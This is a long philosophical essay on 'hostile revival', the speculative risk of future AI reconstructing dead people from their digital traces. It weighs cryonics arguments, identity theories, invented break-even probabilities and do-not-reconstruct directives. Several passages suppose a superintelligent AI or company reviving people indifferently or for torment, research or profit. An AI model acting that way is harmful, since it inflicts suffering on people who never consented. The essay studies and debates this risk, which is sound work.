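# Protecting people against hostile future revival: data deletion, do-not-reconstruct directives and control of the technology

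## What hostile revival is and what it would require

Hostile revival would mean using advanced AI to rebuild a dead person, from the records they left behind, as a being with experiences, either to hurt or exploit them or without caring whether they suffer. No one can do this today, but future technology might make it possible. The idea developed alongside a small literature on "digital immortality", written largely by people who hope that AI will one day bring them back. That hope leads to the fear of hostile revival because a method that let a loving descendant revive someone could also be used by people who wanted to harm them.

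Suppose a retired teacher dies of heart failure at eighty, leaving twenty years of messages, photographs and voice notes on two old phones and a cloud account. Her children keep what they want and forget the rest. Years later a stranger gets hold of all of it, perhaps through a data breach or by buying the assets of a bankrupt storage company. What the stranger can do with it depends mostly on when this happens.

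Everything in that archive is a trace, meaning any surviving record or effect of a person from which someone could infer facts about them. The teacher's DNA on an old envelope is also a trace, and so are her pupils' memories of her. A reconstruction is a working model of a particular person built from traces, whether or not the model has experiences. A revival is a reconstruction that does have experiences and that, on some views of identity, is the original person living again. If the reviver wants the teacher to live well, the revival is benign. She is reconstructable if she left enough traces for a capable future party to reconstruct her.

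### What the stranger can do in 2026

A stranger who obtains the archive now can use it to make a chatbot that imitates the teacher. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) lists the usual raw material as posts, emails, text messages, photographs, videos and voice recordings, all of which the teacher left. A language model uses these to answer in the first person, in roughly the dead person's manner, and more expensive versions add a voice or a moving face. Prices run from a few dollars a session to thousands for a custom video avatar. The CBS News report *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026) describes startups that sell such simulations to family and friends.

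Strangers already make AI imitations of dead people without permission. Spitale and Germani describe how fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him, which outraged his parents, who had not consented. They also relay a warning about "puppetry", in which a user prompts the bot to say things the real person would never have said. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, think that unauthorised imitations by unconnected people are most likely to be of celebrities and historical figures. An obscure teacher therefore has some protection for now, but only because nobody has a reason to imitate them.

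Such a chatbot can damage her reputation and distress her children, but it almost certainly cannot hurt her, because nothing in it appears to feel anything. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, classify chatbots as reconstructions of behaviour without internal states. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, build language-model copies of living people and have reason to think well of them, yet they too are "almost certain" that the current generation cannot feel pain. A bot's seeming real to the people who loved the original is weak evidence that it feels anything. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reported a small study suggesting that this impression may depend more on emotional fit than on factual accuracy, so a bot can convince the teacher's family and still get facts about her life wrong.

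### From imitation to a being that can suffer

Revival would require a conscious system, and philosophers have not settled whether a computer could be conscious. *Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes two opposing views. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so silicon arranged in the right way would work as well as neurons.

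Chalmers agrees with the functionalists and argues from a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness must either vanish abruptly at a single replacement, fade while they keep insisting that nothing is different, or remain. Chalmers finds the first two possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that a full functional duplicate of a brain would be conscious.

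The argument covers duplicates of the brain's inner workings. A language model loaded with somebody's messages is not one, because it reproduces only some of the brain's outputs, and by other means. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that today's chatbots feel anything, but it doesn't prove that they don't, since, as Chalmers says, nobody has a "consciousness meter".

Revival may be possible even if the biological theorists are right. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, points out that a future AI could put the finished model into a brain grown from biological neurons.

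Turchin and Sitelew object to the inconsistency of calling a model "almost my copy" when things go well and "just a computer program" when they go badly. Their objection applies to everyone who wants to be revived. If a reconstruction is good enough to count as the teacher's return to life, it is good enough to suffer. Benign and hostile revival also need the same technology.

### Indirect mind uploading

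Alexey Turchin, a life-extension advocate who has written extensively on the subject, calls reconstructing a person from their data "indirect mind uploading", after a phrase of the writer Paul Almond. It would use only the traces a person's mind has left, whereas direct uploading would scan the brain. It rests on the expectation that a superintelligent AI will one day be able to infer the mind from those traces. Turchin treats this as an inverse problem, like working out the shape of a bell from recordings of its sound.

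Chalmers calls this "reconstructive uploading" and takes it seriously because human minds share a common design, so a reconstructor would only need to recover from the records what distinguishes one person from others. He thinks it is "not out of the question" that a superintelligence could get a long way toward reconstructing someone from video, writings, genetic material and other people's testimony. This is a philosopher's judgement about what is possible, and it isn't based on any experiment.

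Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes several ways in which an AI might proceed, three of them in some detail.

**Adjusting a general model.** The AI starts with a general model of a human mind and adjusts it until it behaves like the teacher. It sets the model's sex, implants memories, compares the model's replies with the teacher's recorded replies, and adjusts the model again. This is fairly simple if the data are plentiful and well organized, but Turchin expects only a rough likeness, close to a very advanced chatbot.

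**Extrapolating from records.** The AI puts the teacher's messages in date order and predicts the next one. This method needs a great deal of data but comparatively little computing, and no explicit model of a brain. Turchin speculates that with rich enough recordings and a simple enough mind, it might predict a person's stream of consciousness. He doesn't address whether a prediction of thoughts would itself think.

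**Simulating a whole life.** The AI starts with the teacher's DNA and the conditions of her childhood, simulates her development, and adjusts the simulation until the girl grows into the woman who wrote those messages. This method suits people who left few records. In the largest version, the AI simulates all of human history together, because lives overlap and one piece of evidence can narrow down what many minds were like. It saves each mind at the moment of death and moves it into a second simulation as an afterlife.

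Turchin also mentions brute-force search for the function that turns a person's inputs into their outputs, and reasoning from very small clues by a very intelligent system. Some facts would be permanently lost whichever method the AI used, and he proposes filling these gaps at random. For example, if a friend remembers a dead man only as John S., the man might return as John Smith or John Simpson.

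Simulating a person's life to revive them carries its own danger, because a faithful simulation includes the pain in that life. Turchin would switch off experience above some threshold of agony, but he concedes that the more an AI skips, the less exact the revived person will be. A reviver who wanted accuracy and did not care about the simulated people would skip nothing, which would be hostile revival even without malice.

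Two of these routes exist in some form in 2026. Turchin's example of extrapolation was GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and today's chatbots of the dead are far better descendants of it. Adjustment exists in a crude form. Turchin and Sitelew give a commercial language model a book-length file of facts about a person and correct it wherever the person says it is wrong. They report mixed accuracy. Nobody has a general model of a human mind, so they adjust a model trained mostly on human writing. Their method also relies on a living subject to do the checking, which the teacher cannot do.

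Neither whole-life simulation nor any other form of revival exists. Turchin and Chernyakov, who want technological resurrection to happen, say that no method of it is currently possible. They assign the simulation of history to an AI that runs on a large part of the Sun's energy. That figure is speculative, but it gives some idea of how far off they think resurrection by simulation is.

### Whose life it would be

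On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view, a revived teacher who remembered her classroom would be the woman who died, and revival would be like waking from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, the teacher would still be dead, and the revived person would be someone new who believed she was the teacher.

The pessimist can point to a copy made while the original is alive. Chalmers imagines that a machine scans the brain of a man named Dave without harming it and creates a digital Dave alongside the biological one. Most people would say that the biological one is Dave. If the digital one is not Dave in that case, it is hard to see why destroying the original would make it Dave. The optimist answers with gradual replacement again. If one per cent of Dave's brain is replaced each month for a hundred months, no single month looks like the one in which he died, and the same process becomes an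 instant upload if it is sped up enough.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he is unsure. The optimist's case seems weaker for revival from traces than for a brain scan. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity across, and there are no such stages between a death and a reconstruction decades later. Philosophers as a group offer little guidance. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that did not cover uploading but asked about teletransportation, where a machine destroys a body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31 per cent death.

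Turchin separates the question of how similar a copy is ("informational identity") from the question of whether it will be me ("observer identity"), and leaves the second for future AI to solve. For the first, he suggests a strict standard, under which a copy is the same person if it differs from the original by less than a person changes during a night's sleep. He advises people to save as much information about themselves as they can, in case it turns out to matter. Someone who fears hostile revival could conclude from the same uncertainty that they should leave less information, because the person revived might be them.

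Hostile revival has a victim on either view, but the views differ about who it is. If the revived person is the teacher, torment after revival is a future harm to her like any other, and precautions against it are ordinary self-interest. If the revived person is someone new, the teacher herself cannot be tormented. Her privacy, reputation and stated wishes may still deserve respect, but the one who suffers is the newcomer, who never agreed to anything and might disagree with the teacher about whether she ought to exist. Taking precautions is then a kindness to a stranger, and the teacher has no more reason to worry about a victim with her memories than about one with somebody else's. A commenter on Turchin and Sitelew's article considered greater efforts to prevent a copy and reached much the same conclusion, that suffering is the same whichever character has it.

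Writers on revival often call this danger an s-risk, short for suffering risk, but the term has two meanings. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, follows Althaus and Gloor in defining s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Turchin also uses the term for an AI that tortures one resurrected person for eternity. The suffering of one person, even one with no power to end her life, falls far short of the first definition. Hostile revival would fit both meanings if a hostile party revived billions of people, or ran a vast number of copies of one person, which is easier with software than with bodies. The Center also separates intentional s-risks from incidental ones, which are side effects of other large projects. Hostile revivers can be divided in the same way into the cruel and the indifferent.

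### The four conditions

For hostile revival to happen to the teacher, four things must all be true:

1. Enough traces of her survive.
2. The capability to revive a person from such traces exists.
3. A hostile party has both the traces and the capability, and wants to use them.
4. No one stops that party.

Write T, C, H and N for these conditions. The chance of hostile revival is then

P = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(H given T and C) × P(N given T, C and H).

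Nobody has the evidence to determine any of these factors, so every figure is a guess. With arbitrary values of one half, one fifth, one twentieth and one half, the product is 1 in 400. Halving any factor halves the product, and reducing any factor to zero removes the risk.

That arithmetic holds only if the other factors stay fixed, and they may not. The number of traces a reviver needs depends on how good the technology is. A deletion that would stop a reviver in 2050 might not stop one in 2150 who needs only DNA and a few letters.

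Leaving fewer traces, or deleting existing ones, makes the first condition harder to meet. This doesn't depend on the reviver's cooperation, so it works against both cruel and careless revivers, but it also blocks benign ones. The teacher can delete the files in her cloud account, but not her pupils' memories of her.

Control of the technology blocks the second condition if it prevents anyone from developing the capability, and the third if it keeps the capability or the archives away from hostile parties. Turchin and Chernyakov list the most likely "resurrectors" as a friendly superintelligence, an AI that wants an accurate simulation of its own past, relatives who want someone back, and the dead person, who can only set terms in advance. The list doesn't include anyone who wants to torture the people they revive. But the AI simulating its past might be indifferent to the people in the simulation,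 and a relative in a hurry might settle for a damaged version, so controls that screen only for malice would miss both.

A do-not-reconstruct directive, a person's recorded instruction that no one may reconstruct them after death, mainly works against the fourth condition by giving a court, an archive or a relative grounds to intervene. It may also weaken the third by deterring a reviver who is careless but would rather not break a rule. Directives and controls on the technology have to keep working for as long as the traces last, unlike a completed deletion.

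## Why some people would rather not be reconstructable

Anyone who deletes their archive to escape hostile revival also gives up some chance of benign revival. Most of the philosophical debate about whether that chance is worth having has been about cryonics, the practice of freezing the bodies or brains of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

### Ettinger's bet

Robert Ettinger, a university physics instructor, made the first serious case for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He argued that people who are frozen and never revived are no worse off than if they had been buried, while those who are revived get a second life in a splendid future. That life would be worth so much, in his view, that "even slender odds would be worth embracing".

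The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, uses game theory to describe what he calls the standard argument for freezing. According to this argument, freezing is a weakly dominant choice, meaning that it never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. The argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of the outcomes, which nobody knows.

In the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, Richard Gibson sets out the choice to be frozen as a bet, using a table of scores. Freezing scores +1 if it works and −0.5 if it fails, for the wasted money. Refusing scores −1 if freezing would have worked, for the missed chance, and 0 if it would not. Gibson adds up the scores for each choice and gets +0.5 for freezing and −1 for refusing. Adding them treats success and failure as equally likely. The table also omits the possibility of a revival that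 goes badly. If we add revival into misery as a third outcome, scored at −2 for those who chose freezing and 0 for those who refused, freezing totals −1.5, which is worse than the −1 for refusing.

In a passage that the magazine Vice quotes, Ettinger promises a wonderful world on two conditions, "if civilization endures, if the Golden Age materializes". But civilization could endure and learn to revive people without a golden age.

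### The trap objection

Story's objection starts from "trap situations", in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and they have no power to end it. Examples are prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death and, Story thinks, many people with both late-stage Alzheimer's disease and intractable depression. Story then argues that being in a trap situation can be worse than being dead, which every major theory of why death is bad allows.

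A frozen person cannot choose who looks after the body, when revival happens or what kind of world it happens in. The organisation that accepted the body may have vanished by then. Somebody might therefore revive them into a situation that is worse than staying dead and that they cannot escape. One realistic outcome of this kind is enough to show that freezing is not weakly dominant, so the objection needs no probabilities either. Ettinger had told people who disliked the future that they could "climb back into the freezer", but a trapped person would not have that option.

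Story counts only revival scenarios that are both plausible and clearly worse than no revival. Simulators who punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony are logically possible, but no evidence supports them, so a sensible person can ignore them. A botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain before a final death is hardly worse than no revival. Two other scenarios meet both conditions. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI keep a revived person alive for agonising research, because someone from the past is a rare source of knowledge. In the other, a company runs an uploaded mind at 10,000 times normal speed in a virtual world that the person finds unbearably tedious, so that fifty years for the company are 500,000 years for the person. The company will not let its profitable residents opt out.

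An earlier version, Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, gives two more examples that don't require anyone to intend harm. The freezing process might damage the brain so badly that the revived person lives for centuries with severe dementia. Or the person might wake in a society too strange for them ever to adjust to. Minerva (2021), also in *Cryonics*, makes a similar point, that someone from the remote past might find life unbearable without the cognitive or biological tools that future people have developed to live in their world.

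The trap objection shows only that freezing carries a risk, and Story says it might still be a good bet. To show that it is, someone would have to argue that traps are unlikely compared with good outcomes, and Story doubts that anyone can do this yet. The 2022 version went further and called refusal "arguably the safer and better option". That doesn't follow from the existence of a risk, and the later article is right to drop the claim.

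Story credits two earlier writers with noticing the possibility of traps, Francesca Minerva in a book on the moral problems of cryonics (2018) and Tena Thau in *Cryonics for all?* (2020). Thau asks whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics, and argues from beneficence for promoting it. If a government did require it, people would be making Ettinger's bet without having chosen to.

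No philosopher seems to have answered Story directly in print. In the closest later work, *Cryonics Wager* (2024), Shao agrees that the returns from cryonics may be negative because they depend on how future people choose to treat those they revive. Shao adds that cryonics is safer for people who are talented and kind and who hold a weak view of personal identity, and these may be the people who want it least.

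### From a frozen body to an archive

Being frozen requires signing up and finding $80,000 or more, usually through life insurance, so the trap objection implies that someone considering it is safe doing nothing. The retired teacher with two old phones and a cloud account never chose to be revivable, but she has an archive anyway. For her, refusing the bet takes effort, and it may deprive her children of an archive they would like to keep. She needs to know whether the risk of being reconstructable outweighs the hope, not just that the risk exists.

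The history of cryonics supports Story's doubts about who will be in charge of the remains. In *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, bheater writes that only one body frozen before 1974 is still preserved, and that the others thawed when the companies storing them failed. These people lost their chance of revival, but nobody captured them. When a company storing an archive fails, however, its creditors can sell the archive intact, and more than once.

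A frozen brain is also easier to destroy than the teacher's messages, copies of which are on the phones of everyone she wrote to. Nectome, a company that preserves brains chemically, is prepared to cremate a client's remains, on the client's earlier instructions, if a malicious AI or malicious people threaten to get hold of them. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay that Nectome paid for, describes this arrangement, which depends on there being one brain, held by one custodian.

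Brain damage is the one of Story's examples that applies most directly to reconstruction from archives. Turchin points out that there are many more ways of getting a mind slightly wrong than of getting it right, just as a name has many misspellings. He thinks that if an AI filled the gaps in someone's records at random, the most likely result would be a damaged copy that suffers. He proposes starting from a general model of a working human mind, so that wrong guesses produce a different but healthy person, though a careless reviver might skip this step.

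### The break-even ratio

The teacher's question has a simple form. Let b be the chance of benign revival and h the chance of hostile revival. Let V be how good a benign revival would be for her, and B how bad a hostile one would be, with no revival at all counting as zero. Being reconstructable is a bad bet if

h × B > b × V, or equivalently B/V > b/h.

She breaks even if hostile revival is b/h times as bad as benign revival is good. If it is worse than that, she would do better to leave no usable traces.

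Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that out of 1,000,000 possible futures she has a benign revival in 9,300 and a hostile one in 700. The ratio is 9,300/700, or about 13. The bet is bad only for someone who thinks hostile revival more than about 13 times as bad as benign revival is good. The answer moves a great deal with the guess about hostile revivers:

| Hostile revivals (invented) | Benign revivals (invented) | Break-even ratio |
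|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9,300 | about 1,330 |
| 700 | 9,300 | about 13 |
| 7,000 | 9,300 | about 1.3 |

Whether someone should keep their archive depends partly on how many hostile revivals there would be, which nobody knows. If there were 7, nearly everyone who would enjoy a second life should keep their archive, but if there were 7,000, anyone who thinks the harm of torment even slightly outweighs the benefit of a good life should delete it.

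If someone can't choose between the three rows and treats the guesses as equally likely, the expected number of hostile revivals is the average of the three, about 2,570, rather than the middle guess. The ratio then falls to 3.6. Most of that average comes from the most pessimistic guess.

The 990,000 futures in which nobody revives her do not affect the ratio, so the overall chance of revival changes how much the bet matters but not whether it is good or bad. Suppose that a benign revival is worth fifty good years to her, that a hostile one is twenty times as bad as a benign one is good, and that deletion would remove all chance of either. With the 700 figure, deleting everything is then worth about twelve weeks of good life to her. If both kinds of revival are a thousand times less likely, it is worth about two hours, which is probably less time than the deletion would take her.

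A "benign" reviver means well but can still trap the person they revive, as the cases of the strange society and the damaged brain show. If a tenth of the 9,300 benign revivals end in traps as bad as the hostile ones, there are 8,370 good outcomes and 1,630 bad ones, and the ratio of good to bad drops from 13 to about 5, so people who fear revival have reason to worry about incompetence at least as much as malice.

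Duration alone, even Story's 500,000 years, doesn't make a hostile revival 13 times as bad as a benign one is good, because a machine that can prolong misery can also prolong a good life, and many people who want revival hope for one with no fixed end. The bioethicist David Shaw, whom Story discusses, calls the possible benefit of cryonics "virtually infinite". If we take that literally, an endless trap is infinitely bad, and the sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The case for a high ratio therefore has to rest on the view that the worst experiences are worse, hour for hour, than the best ones are good. Many people find this plausible when they compare an hour of the worst pain they can imagine with an hour of the greatest pleasure, but nobody has measured it for a revived mind, whose capacity for either might be very different.

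V is also hard to estimate because living in the distant future would probably be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that a person can't know the feel of beforehand and that changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Story compares the person considering revival to someone in 400 BCE trying to judge whether life in the present-day United States would suit them. This seems to make good outcomes harder to judge than bad ones, since the teacher can't tell whether she would enjoy a civilization she cannot picture but can be fairly sure that agony would be bad for her.

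The arithmetic also assumes that deletion reduces the chances of benign and hostile revival by the same proportion. Turchin disputes this for people who announce that they refuse revival.

### Why a hostile party would want a past person

Almost everything now depends on h, and there is a good argument that it is very small. Most of the powerful parties one might fear would not be interested in reviving the dead. An AI that wanted the raw materials in preserved bodies, for example, would take them without reviving anyone. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, expects AI to dominate the future and does not expect revival in that scenario. Minerva thinks that even ordinary human descendants may have no interest in reviving people they have no meaningful connection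 with.

A party that did want human-like minds, for labour or even for torment, could make new ones. An AI that rebuilds people by adjusting a general model already has a working human mind before it uses the teacher's archive. Turning that mind into the teacher takes extra work, and someone who wants a mind to exploit or torment gains nothing from it.

The argument that creating new minds takes fewer resources than reviving old ones also counts against benign revival. Turchin considers the objection that a kind civilization should create new, happy people instead of spending resources on maladapted old ones. He replies that people have bonds and obligations to particular individuals. Society cares for the terminally ill although new babies would take fewer resources, and someone who misses their mother does not want a substitute. So the argument rules out only those revivers, kind or cruel,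 who have no use for a particular person or a genuine inhabitant of the past. The remaining hostile motives are punishment, experiment and historical curiosity.

Anyone who wanted to punish a dead person would need that person, or a reconstruction they took to be that person. People have wanted to punish the dead before. In 1661 the restored English monarchy had Oliver Cromwell's body dug up and hanged. Future people may also condemn things that are now ordinary, such as eating meat, and an archive that makes someone reconstructable would contain the evidence against them. However, people seeking vengeance have usually targeted the famous. For an ordinary person such as a teacher to be punished, a regime would have to punish whole generations, which would require advanced technology, a lasting interest in past wrongs and a great deal of spare capacity.

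Experimenters could ordinarily use new digital minds, but if a future society protected those minds and not the records of the dead, the dead would be more convenient subjects. A contributor to *Survey*, an online collection of plausible stories in which cryonics works but the result is bad, imagines future ethics boards forbidding certain experiments on human minds. Researchers then turn to old frozen brains, which the rules on human subjects do not cover.

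In Story's example of the valuable specimen, the motive is historical curiosity, and the victim's rarity matters. Companies have frozen only hundreds of people, while billions have left digital archives. If a cruel historian wanted a thousand subjects from five billion archives (these figures are also invented), the teacher's chance of being picked would be one in five million. But being one of billions gives no protection against a party that revives everyone at once, for instance by simulating history. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* suggests that an AI civilization might value records of past people much as a rich person might keep a great-grandmother's notes, and might one day revive preserved people "for some strange purpose". The essay offers this as a source of hope, since one such purpose might be to trade them to kinder aliens, but it seems at least as good a reason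 for worry.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), civilizations that simulated evolution or tested theories of consciousness could unintentionally create millions of suffering beings, and digital labour could involve trillions. These numbers depend on assumptions about what future machines will do and whether they will be conscious. They also matter less to the teacher's decision than one might expect, because deleting her archive could spare only copies of her.

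For an obscure person, then, the main risk is probably being revived along with many others by someone indifferent to her. A party simulating the twentieth century for research would put the teacher through a life much like the one she had, and if that life was worth living, the repeat would be too. She would have more to fear if the researchers then kept her running for some further use, or switched to variations in which things go worse. Being singled out for torment would be far worse still, but hardly anyone would have a motive to do that to her.

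Some people argue that a society advanced enough to revive the dead would also be morally advanced. Story answers that this may be true but nobody can know it, and that even a decent society could trap people unintentionally. For example, a virtual world might forbid opting out in order to protect its usual residents. That rule could be sound in general but disastrous for the rare arrival from another century. Story's argument shows that moral progress would not bring h to zero, but it gives no reason to think that h is large.

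### Very small chances of very great harm

If h is tiny, the case against being reconstructable depends on B being enormous. Many philosophers distrust arguments of this kind because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply probabilities by payoffs, a large enough promise will always outweigh your doubts, and you hand over the wallet.

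Critics have often called cryonics a Pascal's mugging because it offers a small chance of a huge benefit. Hostile revival would instead be a small chance of a huge harm. A commenter on *Near mode cryonics*, an online thought experiment that makes this reversal, concludes that a mugging "is a bad deal either way" and that rejecting one does not oblige anyone to accept its opposite. By that standard, someone who dismisses the idea of paying for immortality should not worry about immortal torment.

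The blog Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to an earlier step, the assignment of the probability. It criticises writers who give an implausible, high-stakes claim a "nontrivial" chance, such as one per cent, without new evidence, and then argue from the size of the stakes. One can nearly always name more claims of the same kind, as critics of Pascal's wager do when they bring up other gods who might punish belief in the Christian one. One can do the same with an AI that torments the dead by citing Turchin's benevolent AIs, which would rescue a tormented mind by making so many happy copies of it that the victim should expect to be one of them. Turchin himself calls the idea controversial, and there is no more evidence for the rescuing AIs than for the tormenting ones.

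This criticism seriously weakens the 7,000 row of the table and the practice of averaging that row with the others, because a writer who wants the teacher to delete her archive could get that result by adding a sufficiently pessimistic guess. It is less of a problem for Story, who claims only that traps are a real possibility and offers modest evidence that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it is useful to them. That evidence shows that the motive exists, but it can't show how often such beings will want, or be able, to use the dead.

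Some decision theorists propose treating any probability below a threshold as zero. With the invented figures, a threshold of one in a hundred removes both kinds of revival, and the teacher can manage her records without considering either. A threshold of one in a thousand removes the hostile revivals (700 futures in a million) and keeps the benign ones (9,300 in a million), so being reconstructable looks like an excellent bet. But if she sorts the benign revivals into ten equally likely varieties, each occurs in 930 futures in a million and falls below the same threshold. The rule is not a reliable guide here because its result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities.

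A probability of 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent, is too large to be Pascalian. People fasten seat belts against much smaller chances of dying on any one journey. Anyone who sincerely believed the figure would be right to act on it, but nobody has a reason to believe it over one a hundred times smaller.

### If the revived person is someone else

The science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl (2011) declined an offer of immortality by quoting John Dryden's translation of the Roman poet Lucretius: "The new-made man would be another thing." Lucretius had imagined a dead person's atoms coming back together by chance, and denied that this would matter to the person who had died.

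Someone who is merely unsure whether a revived person would be her can ignore that doubt when working out the ratio. If the teacher thinks there is a one in four chance, her reasons to hope for benign revival and to fear hostile revival both shrink to a quarter, so the ratio stays at 13. The ratio changes only if benign and hostile revivers would produce copies of different quality. If careless revivers made copies only half as likely to be her, it would double to about 27. This may be part of why Shao thinks cryonics is safer for people with a weak view of identity, though they also have less to gain from it.

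If the teacher is certain, like Lucretius, that the revived person would not be her, the only remaining question is whether it is moral to leave behind materials from which somebody might make a new person. Many people believe that we have no duty to create a happy person but a strong duty not to create a miserable one. On that view, the 700 hostile revivals count fully against leaving the materials, and the 9,300 benign ones do nothing to offset them. This makes the case for deletion stronger than it was when the victim was the teacher herself, although the reviver would bear most of the blame for any torment. Someone who rejects the asymmetry between these duties, and thinks that creating a happy life is good in itself, would again weigh the benign revivals against the hostile ones, which they outnumber by about 13 to 1.

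Her desires may also give her interests that survive her death. An essay from the Prindle Institute on AI versions of dead actors discusses desire theory, the view that frustrating what a person wanted harms them, even if they are dead when it happens. Under this view, burying someone who wanted to be cremated harms them. If the teacher wanted nobody to reconstruct her, even a kind and successful revival would do her some harm. If she wanted to come back, her children would wrong her by wiping the phones. The essay's main case is the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. He had wanted to appear in the film that used his likeness, so it is hard to find a desire that the film frustrated.

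### How much weight suffering gets

Under the ratio test, each person must decide how to compare B with V, and ethical theories differ on this more than the invented probabilities vary. A classical utilitarian counts a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally, so the break-even figure stays at 13 and the choice depends on how intense and how long each revival would be.

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to producing happiness. For someone who counts suffering double, the bet turns bad once hostile revival is only about 6.6 times as intense, or as long, as benign revival. Some people go further and think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torment. They would reject the bet in all three rows of the table, whether the chance of hostile revival is 7 in a million or 7,000 in a million. Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering,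 would reject most benign revivals as well, because even a good second life contains some pain and its pleasures don't count.

If no happiness can outweigh a small risk of extreme torment, then it is wrong to have children or to save a stranger's life, since the child or stranger might later be tortured. A few philosophers do oppose having children, but most people drawn to the argument against revival would not go that far, so they need a reason to treat revival differently. One possible reason is that a digitally revived person might be trapped in suffering that outlasts a human lifetime. Another is that they might have nobody to protect them, whereas a child has parents and laws.

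The choice also depends on one's theory of death. According to deprivation theories, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, so missing a benign revival would be a real loss, much as in Gibson's table. Epicureans hold that death is nothing to the dead. If they are right, the teacher loses nothing if a benign revival never happens, but a hostile revival would still harm a living person. An Epicurean who thinks she would be the revived person therefore has some reason to delete her archive and no self-interested reason to keep it.

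People can also reach the cautious answer just because they dislike risk, without any special theory of suffering. Story notes that cryonics may not appeal to the highly risk-averse even if traps are unlikely. A person can reasonably refuse to bet their house on a fair coin toss, and someone that cautious might want a ratio of 50 or 100 before leaving twenty years of messages behind. Someone more adventurous could look at the same guesses and keep backups of everything.

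## Whether refusing revival leaves only hostile revivers

If the retired teacher leaves a note with her archive forbidding anyone to reconstruct her, a decent reviver will obey it, but a cruel or indifferent one will not. Turchin argues that someone who refuses revival because she fears an evil AI therefore "paradoxically only increases her chances" of being revived by one. He and Sitelew repeat the point in *Sideloading*, warning that only hostile superintelligences will revive a person who has not consented.

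In the previous section's invented figures, a million futures contain 9,300 benign revivals and 700 hostile ones, so 7 per cent of her revivals are hostile. If her directive stops 9,000 of the benign revivals, 300 remain, carried out by well-meaning people who never see the directive or think they know better. Hostile revivers ignore it, so all 700 hostile revivals still happen and the hostile share rises to 70 per cent.

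Turchin is right that the directive raises the share of revivals that are hostile, but it doesn't raise their number, as a respondent pointed out when Turchin made the argument on an internet forum. There are 700 hostile revivals both before and after the directive. Similarly, a "no salesmen" sign makes pushy salesmen a larger share of those who ring because it keeps the others away, not because it attracts more pushy ones.

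A commenter on *Sideloading* added that the same argument applies to refusing anything. If you don't consent to something, only people who don't care about consent will do it to you, but that is a poor reason to consent to something you don't want. Consenting adds milder cases, which improves the average but leaves the worst cases unchanged. The commenter suspects the argument appeals to people because they feel there is only one of them, so a better average seems to make that one person better off.

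### Two ways of counting

If somebody has revived the teacher, the directive raises the probability that she is in hostile hands from 7 to 70 per cent. The probability that a hostile party will revive her at all is 0.07 per cent with or without the directive. On waking, she would have good reason to consider the first probability, and remembering that she had signed a directive would be bad news about where she was, even though signing it had not made hostile revival more likely.

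Turchin thinks only the first figure matters. The respondent replied that the teacher experiences nothing in the futures where nobody revives her, and that this is better than suffering. The respondent also suggested counting those futures as neutral, which gives 700 bad futures in a million in both cases.

One of Turchin's reasons comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world constantly splits into branches. A person's "measure", roughly the weight of the branches that contain them, would then shrink by many orders of magnitude every second, yet nobody takes this into account when making decisions. The respondent answered that a person can count all the branches that grow out of the present moment as their own future, in which case nothing has been lost. A simpler answer is that shrinking all the outcomes by the same factor doesn't change which option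 is best, so people can safely ignore it. That answer doesn't apply to a do-not-reconstruct directive, which shrinks only the benign outcomes.

Turchin's other reason is that people who care about their total measure could increase it by forgetting things until their minds matched many others. In *Magic by forgetting*, he imagines someone with a rare disease who meditates until their mind is blank, like the minds of a thousand healthy counterparts in parallel worlds. If the person's next experience is a random draw from all of these minds, they will almost certainly wake up healthy. Commenters showed that the trick gains nothing overall. With three counterparts, one of them ill, the ill one has a two-thirds chance of a cure, but each of the two healthy ones now has a one-third chance of waking up ill. Turchin accepted this, but said that the trick would still suit an ill person who didn't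 care about the others. If anything, the example counts against his view, because the trick works by improving the ill person's relative odds, and someone who adds up the harm to all three would have no reason to use it.

The respondent's best argument compared two cases. In the first, someone suffers at −5,000 units per unit of time for ten minutes and then has no more experiences. In the second, the same ten minutes are followed by ten trillion years at −4,999. The second case has a slightly better average, so a person who cared only about averages would have to choose it, although it contains vastly more suffering. The philosopher Derek Parfit had similarly objected that average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the average well-being of the people in them, counts millions of tormented lives as better than a single life of slightly worse torment.

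The same problem arises for Turchin's claim, although it is about shares of futures rather than averages over time. If the teacher faces 700 hostile revivals and no benign ones, the hostile share is 100 per cent. Adding 7,000 more hostile revivals and one benign one lowers that share to 99.99 per cent. Judged by the share alone, this would be an improvement.

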